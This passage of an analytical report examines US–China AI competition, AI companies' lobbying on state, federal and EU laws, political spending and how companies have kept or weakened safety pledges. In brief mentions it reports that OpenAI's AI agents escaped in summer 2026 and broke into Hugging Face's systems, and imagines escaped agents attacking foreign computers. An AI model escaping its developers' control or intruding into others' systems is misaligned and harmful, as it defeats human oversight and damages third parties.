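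These figures compare public models. American labs have stronger models they have not released, so their real lead is probably larger, though Chinese labs may have unreleased models too. Epoch AI's estimate also covers open-weight models in general, not only Chinese ones. The lead varies by subject, and the lead in cybersecurity may matter more for national security than an average across many tests.

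If every American lab slowed to half speed and Chinese labs kept going at full speed, the Chinese labs would gain half a month on the Americans each month. But Chinese labs might slow down too, because they learn from American research and sometimes distill American models. The table shows how long the American lead would last if Chinese labs stayed at full speed or slowed to three quarters speed.

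| American lead at the start | Chinese labs at full speed | Chinese labs at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

A lab at half speed takes twice as long to do the same work, so safety researchers would gain half of the time shown. If the lab had a three-month lead and its rival stayed at full speed, the researchers would gain only three months. Dario Amodei wants an extra year or two. In this example, the United States could gain more than a year only if it had the larger lead and Chinese labs also slowed down.

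Amodei can favor both pacing and strict export controls because he treats competition with China as a limit on how long democracies can slow down without a global agreement. A larger lead would let them slow down for longer. In 2024 he described an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if America had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of it to work on safety.

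Government policy has not consistently protected that lead. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said strict export controls were still a crucial next step. The Trump administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 chips to China, with conditions. Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology, because Chinese developers will otherwise build their own chips. Selling to China might help American industry in the long run, but it would also shorten the time American labs could safely move more slowly.

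Theft could quickly erase the American lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of security from 1 to 5, on which a lab at level 5 could withstand the best-funded government hackers. Outside experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. If a company trains a better model without protecting it, China might steal it. A delay to improve security can therefore protect the American lead, even though it slows the company down. Part of Anthropic's six-week delay in November was for security improvements.

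*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, argues that a lead that can disappear quickly is a poor reason to give up lasting safety rules. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, according to figures published in 2025. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that deregulation would weaken defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

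The small lead also supports the opposite worry, since a country can quickly lose a three-month lead. Abiri's claim about the burden of rules is more useful. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. But AI moves faster than most industries, so a delay of a few months matters more. Rules on reporting incidents or protecting model weights would cause much less delay than a limit on capability, so the China argument is weaker against them.

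### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, writes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that many people who promote the story gain from it through investments or looser rules.

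China's published plans support much of this. Transformer reports that the country's main AI strategy, called AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The strategy aims to spread AI through industry, partly to help with an aging population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which an all-out race would probably require.

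But *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a few companies and one between two superpowers. Public plans are also weak evidence about secret ones. And a government that treats AI as ordinary technology today could change its mind after one dramatic demonstration.

China could also overtake the United States without racing, because a Chinese company that only wants to sell better software will still catch up with American labs if they stop and it continues. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is a good answer to the claim that China will race whatever America does, but a weaker answer to concerns about ordinary commercial competition from Chinese labs.

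### What Chinese developers have said

The leaders of China's top AI companies have been more ambitious in public than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. He said its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This supports Anthropic's view that export controls slow Chinese labs, although DeepSeek's R1 model showed how much a lab could do with limited hardware.

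Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further in September 2025, telling the company's cloud computing conference that AGI now looked certain and would be a step toward superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years.

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said he had asked the company's own model whether people should keep developing AI that might threaten humanity. Its answer was that stopping would mean giving up on raising the limits of human civilization. Yang agreed that developers should continue, while keeping the risks under control. At the same event, Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American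 labs could use far more computing power for research, while Chinese labs needed most of theirs to serve customers.

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said in November 2025 that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies should warn the public about the dangers. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

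Like American labs, the Chinese companies say they want AGI, acknowledge some dangers and plan to continue. But they have had less money to spend. Transformer put the total raised by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, at about $2 billion, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. The Chinese companies' statements all predate the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, so they are poor evidence of how these companies would respond to a proposal for a joint slowdown now.

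### Would racing make the United States safer?

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race to superintelligence. The United States could lose it. The race could also start a war, because a government that expected to fall permanently behind might attack its rival's data centers first. Taiwan makes this danger worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory. Finally, both countries could neglect safety and lose control of what they built.

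Aschenbrenner replies that America should race so that it can later slow down from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would neither attack nor refuse the terms America offered. It also assumes that American leaders would use their lead to work on safety. The last assumption is the least reliable, because a leader who has justified years of speed by pointing to China can always say that the lead is still too small.

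Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice in a table of payoffs for the United States, where higher numbers are better. They start with the numbers that a supporter of racing might use, then lower two of them because they think a race between the two countries would be more dangerous than supporters assume and winning would bring less power.

| American choice | China doesn't race | China races |
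|---|---|---|
| Don't race | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the two philosophers' changes | 3 | 1 |

With the original numbers, racing is the better choice for America whatever China does. With the revised numbers, racing is still better if China races, but no better than holding back if China doesn't. So the revised numbers alone don't show that America should hold back. The two philosophers' case depends on their further claim that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely.

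That claim greatly changes the result. Suppose there is a 90% chance that China will race if America does. With the revised numbers, America does better by holding back if this would lower the chance of China racing below 60%. With the supporters' numbers, the chance would have to fall below about 27%. The philosophers warn against reading much into their exact numbers, but the comparison shows that the two sides need to argue about how much American restraint would influence China. Anyone who thinks China will race regardless should reject the philosophers' conclusion, but it deserves to be taken seriously by those who think China is mostly reacting to America.

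The risk of extinction would change the calculation again. If losing control of AI is much worse than living with a dominant China, a race between the two countries could be worse for America than letting China race alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this possibility open. Whether it is true depends on how much extra danger a second racer adds, and on whether the country that held back could still make the other more careful.

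One such option is deterrence. In 2025, the researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now works at Meta, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. This might discourage a race without requiring countries to trust each other. But if cyberattacks stopped working, countries would have only missiles to carry out the threat, and a government could start a war by misjudging what was happening inside a data center.

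### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

In September 2026 President Trump said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That month his government also announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could be valuable even between enemies. Without one, if AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake the accident for an act of war.

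Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe them. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement. In November 2024, the White House did publish an agreement between Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would cover far more decisions, but either government could later deny agreeing to it.

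None of these announcements limits how fast either country may develop AI, but they weaken the claim that China will never discuss restraint. Some people use that claim to dismiss a slowdown before anyone has proposed terms. A real limit would need penalties, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for penalties that would restrain a major power.

The United States and China could cooperate on safety research before they settle any of this. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods of aligning AI in the same way, because neither country gains if the other loses control of its systems. Some methods would be hard to share because they also make models more capable, but a test that detects when a model is deceiving its makers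 could help both countries without speeding up either one much.

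## Which AI laws have the companies supported and opposed?

A company's position on a particular law can be better evidence of what it wants than an essay about AI risk, because the law would bind the company and anyone can read the text. But companies often let trade associations argue for them, and members don't always agree with their association. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade association that opposed a California safety bill called SB 1047 (The Nation, 2024). Anthropic later wrote to the governor in the bill's favor.

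### What the laws require

| Law or proposal | Main requirements | What it could slow |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train must guard against catastrophic harm, be able to shut the models down, and hold back any that pose an unreasonable risk | Release, and the start of training if safeguards weren't ready |
| SB 53, California, 2025 (law) | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers | Very little |
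| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 (law) | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Very little; an earlier version would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 (voluntary) | Signers get a simpler way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act; they document their models, respect copyright and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce severe risks | Release, if an assessment finds a serious problem |
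| Federal override of state AI laws (several proposals) | States could not enforce some or all of their AI laws, whether or not federal rules replaced them | Nothing by itself; it removes state limits |

None of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models, so a company's position on them doesn't show whether it favors pacing or intends to keep racing.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

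### Where each company stood

In this table, "unclear" means there is no firm evidence of the company's own position. It does not mean that the company was neutral.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code | Federal override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No position; preferred a federal law | Unclear | Unclear | Signed | Prefers national rules |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Unclear | Unclear | Signed, with reservations | Asked for one national framework |
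| Meta | Raised objections | Called it a positive step | Unclear | Refused to sign | Favors it |
| IBM | Opposed | Unclear | Unclear | Signed | Favors it where state and federal laws overlap |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted companies that follow federal or EU rules to count as compliant | Expressed support once it was signed | Signed | Asked for relief from state laws |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favorable | Supported | Expressed support once it was signed | Signed | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws; wants states free to go further in most areas |
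| Musk and xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Musk supported it | Unclear | Unclear | Signed the safety chapter only | Unclear |

The companies disagreed most clearly over California's SB 1047. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a legislative analysis that listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". ThePrint reported that Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development and deployment. OpenAI took no public position until August 2024, when it said serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government.

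Microsoft told KQED, for *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, that it had not taken a position on the bill and would prefer federal legislation. But The Markup (2024) counted Microsoft among the "tech giants" that opposed the bill and had sent lawmakers long letters.

Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only with changes. In its July 2024 letter, it wrote that its own safety framework had been "a reasonable burden" for a company rich enough to train the models the bill covered. This is useful evidence against the claim that such rules cost too much, because Anthropic had applied its framework to two major product launches. On August 21, after Wiener had amended the bill, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this."

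The amendments weakened the bill by removing the state attorney general's power to sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe and by dropping a planned state oversight office. Anthropic had asked for less enforcement before harm occurs, although Wiener told KQED that he made the changes largely to win over lawmakers and the governor. In the two-firm example, a small but certain fine was enough to make a firm careful, while liability after a disaster had to be far larger. The amendments therefore removed one of the bill's best tools against racing.

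Musk wrote on August 26, 2024, that California should probably pass SB 1047, and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, according to Fortune (2024). By then xAI was training large models, so the bill could have restricted it. His support is therefore better evidence of his views than his signature on the 2023 pause letter, which would have had little effect on xAI.

Some employees also supported California's AI bill more strongly than their employers did. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quoted their statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. OpenAI still opposed the bill.

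SB 53 met milder resistance, probably because it mostly requires companies to publish plans they had already promised to write. A California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter and two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. TechNet wanted amendments.

Meta refused to sign the European code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Google signed, but warned that the act and the code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called other parts of the rules harmful to innovation.

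### Rules on models or rules on uses?

The most common objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated the technology instead of its risky applications. The California Chamber of Commerce made this argument on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, and IBM's "precision regulation" is based on the same argument. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill should have addressed particular applications instead of "hypothetical risks".

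Rules on how AI is used don't work well against the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because criminals will ignore them. According to a California Assembly analysis from June 2024, these "critical harms" include weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer is often the only law-abiding company in a position to prevent them.

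The Chamber was right to criticize an exemption in an early version of the bill. Developers could exempt a model by certifying that it was harmless, but they had to decide this before training, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed that this was confusing. It removed the exemption and proposed that every developer of a covered model assess the model's risks, which made the bill stricter.

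Computing power has also turned out to be a poor way to decide which models a law should cover. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 uses the same figure, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, used less. A computing threshold can miss dangerous models, and in 2026 that is a bigger problem than the one critics had warned about, which was that it would catch harmless ones.

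### One national standard or many state ones?

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged lawmakers to reject SB 1047 and support a national approach, to avoid "an increasingly fragmenting AI regulatory framework". It pointed out that many of the Chamber's members had already made voluntary commitments to the White House.

When state rules differ, a company that trains one model for the whole country might have to test it several ways, and the strictest large state could end up setting policy for everyone else. On frontier safety, though, the differences between states are small so far. Before signing New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53.

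The argument for a national standard also depends on Congress passing one. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws without putting a federal safety law in their place. Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate later removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump tried to discourage state laws with an executive order, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing them.

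Later proposals combined an override of state laws with federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The override would cover state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would threaten laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave states more room to regulate uses of AI such as hiring.

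An override doesn't have to mean weaker rules. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to combine an override with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A company that wants a single strict standard could support that draft, but one that supports an override and opposes the federal rules attached to it is asking for less regulation.

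### Would safety laws punish open-weight developers?

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, defended open models in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would be liable for uses they could not control, and that nobody can shut down a model that other people have already downloaded.

The Assembly committee proposed answers to both concerns. The shutdown requirement would cover only the copies a developer controlled. A company that retrained another developer's open model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would count as the developer of the new version.

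This still left open-weight developers with a heavier burden than others. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less computing power than the amount at which responsibility would move to someone else, so Meta would have had to consider what an altered copy could do before publishing a model. That extra work makes sense for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for most open models, which is why the bill's $100 million threshold mattered so much to smaller developers.

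### The unpublished testing framework of August 2026

Trump's June executive order told officials to set up voluntary testing of advanced models. At a meeting on August 4, the White House showed the resulting framework to the companies but did not publish it. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as attendees, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google. According to Nolan, the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

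The known details come from people familiar with the talks. A developer can give the government a closed model for up to 30 days before release if the model is state of the art and poses national security risks. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models appear to be left out, which could spare Meta and Nvidia some work. But some open-weight developers feared that customers would prefer models with government approval.

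The developer's own staff would reportedly have only limited access to a model while the government reviews it, which could slow development as well as release. That resembles the waiting period Amodei proposed in November. But the government reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready to launch, so a lab's researchers might already have used the model for months before the review.

The framework is also not entirely voluntary in practice, because a lab that refuses a review has reason to fear that the government will block its models. In June the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company on security before they returned. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation,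 which wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Because the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell how much the companies agreed to, so their agreement is poor evidence of their views.

### The bill the Senate blocked on September 29

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, tried to make such reviews compulsory. As Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes it, his bill would have:

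- created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards
- required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release
- required safety plans, and incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security

Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave too much power to the board and the department, and that a federal standard must also deal with "the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He was working with senators from both parties on his own bill about catastrophic risk. Because a single senator can block a request for unanimous consent, its failure doesn't show that most senators opposed compulsory testing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for such testing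 in a newspaper article that same day.

While this happened, technology executives were at the White House signing voluntary commitments. The document says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for some of the largest share sales in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders.

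The bill would have slowed development less than the dispute over it suggests. Its 45-day review would have applied only when a company planned to release a model, so it would not have limited internal use. Unreleased models can also pose risks, as when agents running partly on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Other efforts had stalled too. In mid-September the Senate blocked a "kill switch" bill by Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised on October 1 to keep pushing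 his bill, but expected Congress to be away until after the election.

After the election, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress wanted heavy regulation but would have to get it past a president who favors light regulation. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the veto threat as a way to get milder rules. In November, several nonprofits turned to the courts instead, suing leading AI companies in San Francisco and asking a judge to freeze new models.

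### Political spending in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, competed over AI policy. Leading the Future favors lighter regulation, and Public First favors tighter regulation. The networks' donors are legally and politically distinct from their companies, though news reports often treat them as the same.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount and terms |
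|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as a company | Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the Public First super PACs | $40 million, in two gifts; Anthropic barred its use to influence elections |
| Dario Amodei, personally | Public First's network | $1 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and investors in OpenAI | Leading the Future | Most of the early money for a network that planned to spend $125 million in 2026 |
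| Meta, as a company | Its own super PACs, for state elections | Tens of millions of dollars |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) names OpenAI's president and investors, but not OpenAI itself, as backers of Leading the Future. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) blurs that difference by describing the network as backed by OpenAI. *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) made a similar mistake by giving the impression that Anthropic was funding campaigns. Transformer later revealed, in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, that the money could not be spent that way.

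The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for public education can spend more of its other donations on elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by June 30, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic's first gift made up as much as a quarter of that.

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future opposed him, Public First's side supported him, and he lost in June. That month, Fortune (2026) put spending by groups that favor safety rules at nearly $28 million, more than the $22 million spent by groups such as Leading the Future.

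Both sides then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, as public anger over data centers and jobs grew. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a rival of the groups that backed these candidates, called the losses "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the candidates may have lost for other reasons.

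### Does the lobbying match the statements?

Meta's positions on AI laws mostly match its public statements. Mark Zuckerberg argues for wide release and says labs already have enough reason to be careful, and Meta has objected to SB 1047, refused to sign the European code and funded state campaigns. IBM is also consistent, since it has long asked for laws on how AI is used and opposed a law that regulated models. IBM did sign the European code, but this is only a small exception because the code's strictest chapter covers very large models that IBM doesn't train.

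OpenAI has the widest gap between its statements and its actions on legislation. Sam Altman suggested licensing powerful models in 2023, rejected compulsory approval in 2025 and called for pacing in 2026. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI says frontier safety should be left to the federal government, which is reasonable for national security risks, but its argument would be more convincing if it had campaigned for a federal law as strict as the state bill it opposed. OpenAI also expressed support for the RAISE Act, while a group funded by its president, Greg Brockman, spent heavily against the act's author. Brockman is free to spend his own money, but legislators considering similar laws will probably notice the spending more than the company's statement.

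Google's leaders have said since 2023 that a slowdown would require government involvement. Yet Google opposed SB 1047 as written, and in 2025 it asked the White House to protect developers from liability when others misuse their models. Google could fairly respond that neither position concerned a slowdown. Microsoft has avoided a similar contradiction partly because it took no position on SB 1047.

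Anthropic has called for stricter laws as its warnings have grown stronger. In 2024 it wanted SB 1047 to rely less on enforcement before harm had occurred. In July 2026, when announcing its second donation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to slow or block the deployment of dangerous models. It said its position had changed because the most powerful models were improving so fast. In November, Amodei's five legislative principles went further by covering training and internal use. But in July Anthropic also asked for tighter chip export controls and action against distillation, which would mainly slow its competitors.

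## Have the companies acted as they speak?

The companies' record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some safety promises depend on what their competitors do, which is the clearest evidence that competition has changed their conduct. Both have begun to admit outside evaluators, as they said in September 2026 they would, although OpenAI has so far given evaluators less access than Sam Altman promised. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have kept releasing new models.

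### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. IBM, Nvidia and six others signed in September, and Apple signed in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. None of the commitments limited how fast a company could develop or release AI.

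*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company had a program to detect threats from its own staff. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

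| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73.3% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50.0% |
| Average of all 16 companies | | 53.3% |

These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets no points. The average for protecting weights was 17%, the lowest for any commitment. (The study also gives 22.9%, which is too high to fit its scores for individual companies.) IBM, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero. A zero is less worrying for IBM and Meta, which were publishing the weights of many of their models anyway.

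Companies could also get points without doing anything. Four questions were about labeling AI-generated images and sound, and companies whose models generated neither passed automatically. Without those four points, Anthropic would score 77%.

Every company scored the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only Anthropic had documented a program for detecting insider threats, which costs money and attracts few customers. This fits the expectation that competing companies adopt cheap, visible safety practices more readily than expensive ones. But the study has no scores from before the race intensified, so it can't show whether competition made any company more or less careful.

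### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, also grades AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine developers and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0. The table compares the results with those of the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). "Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for keeping very advanced AI under control.

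| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | C- | F |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D | F |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03 points. A difference that small means very little, because the institute had added two indicators since December. xAI's score fell much more, and the reviewers found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

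Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasized a different finding by the Future of Life Institute, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Yet Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from C+ to B- between the two editions. The index praised the framework's detail and its commitment to outside audits, which may explain the rise. A company's grade can therefore improve even if it weakens or drops the promise that would do most to slow it down.

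The grades are informed opinions, and the experts chose their own weights. Some of the experts also campaign for stricter AI rules. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia have no grades. The evidence stops at June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the September calls for pacing.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, to avoid a race to the bottom.

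OpenAI reasons that its safeguards protect fewer people once a competitor offers the same dangerous help without such safeguards. This makes some sense for misuse, because a criminal will use whichever model is least protected. But it makes much less sense for loss of control, because a competitor's badly controlled AI doesn't make OpenAI's any safer.

Being more careful than the least careful competitor is also a weak standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 50%. OpenAI could weaken its own until they block 51% and still have the stronger safeguards. The other conditions might prevent such a large change, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

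Anthropic already had a similar exception in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and made a bigger change in February 2026. The original 2023 policy promised to pause training more powerful models if the necessary safeguards were not ready. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the third version abandoned the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. Time reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

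Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to promise to stop while competitors continued. In October, Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. Kaplan's reason matches the two-firm example, in which a firm that is careful alone does worst. But a promise to slow down only when ahead doesn't restrain a company that is behind, which is when it is most tempted to hurry.

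Anthropic has not yet faced that test. It had the highest-scoring public model when it announced the six-week delay to its next model in November 2026, so the delay fits the new policy. After signing the White House accord in September, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled this better. In a footnote to his November essay, he wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

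Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the index's panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than OpenAI's provision, which still requires safeguards. But Russell is right that these companies have moved from fixed requirements toward ones they can relax, and Kaplan gave competition as a reason.

### Less time for testing

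OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before its launch in May 2024, and that the company planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

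These reports rely heavily on unnamed sources. Shorter testing also isn't always worse, because software can run thousands of standard tests overnight. But standard tests cover dangers that someone has already thought of. The GPT-4 tester's account suggests that people need time to find the others, so a one-week review will probably miss a problem that takes two months to find.

Some models also had no safety report when they were released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, in a version it called experimental, and published the model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a comparable report because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. Neither company blamed competition, although both were releasing models quickly at the time.

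Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that work on responsible AI was growing but not keeping pace with deployment across the industry. Deployment has grown so fast that this would be true even if no company had cut its safety work.

### Model releases since September 2026

The main releases since Amodei's essay of September 12 include:

| Company | Models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 12 |
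| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Available by late October |
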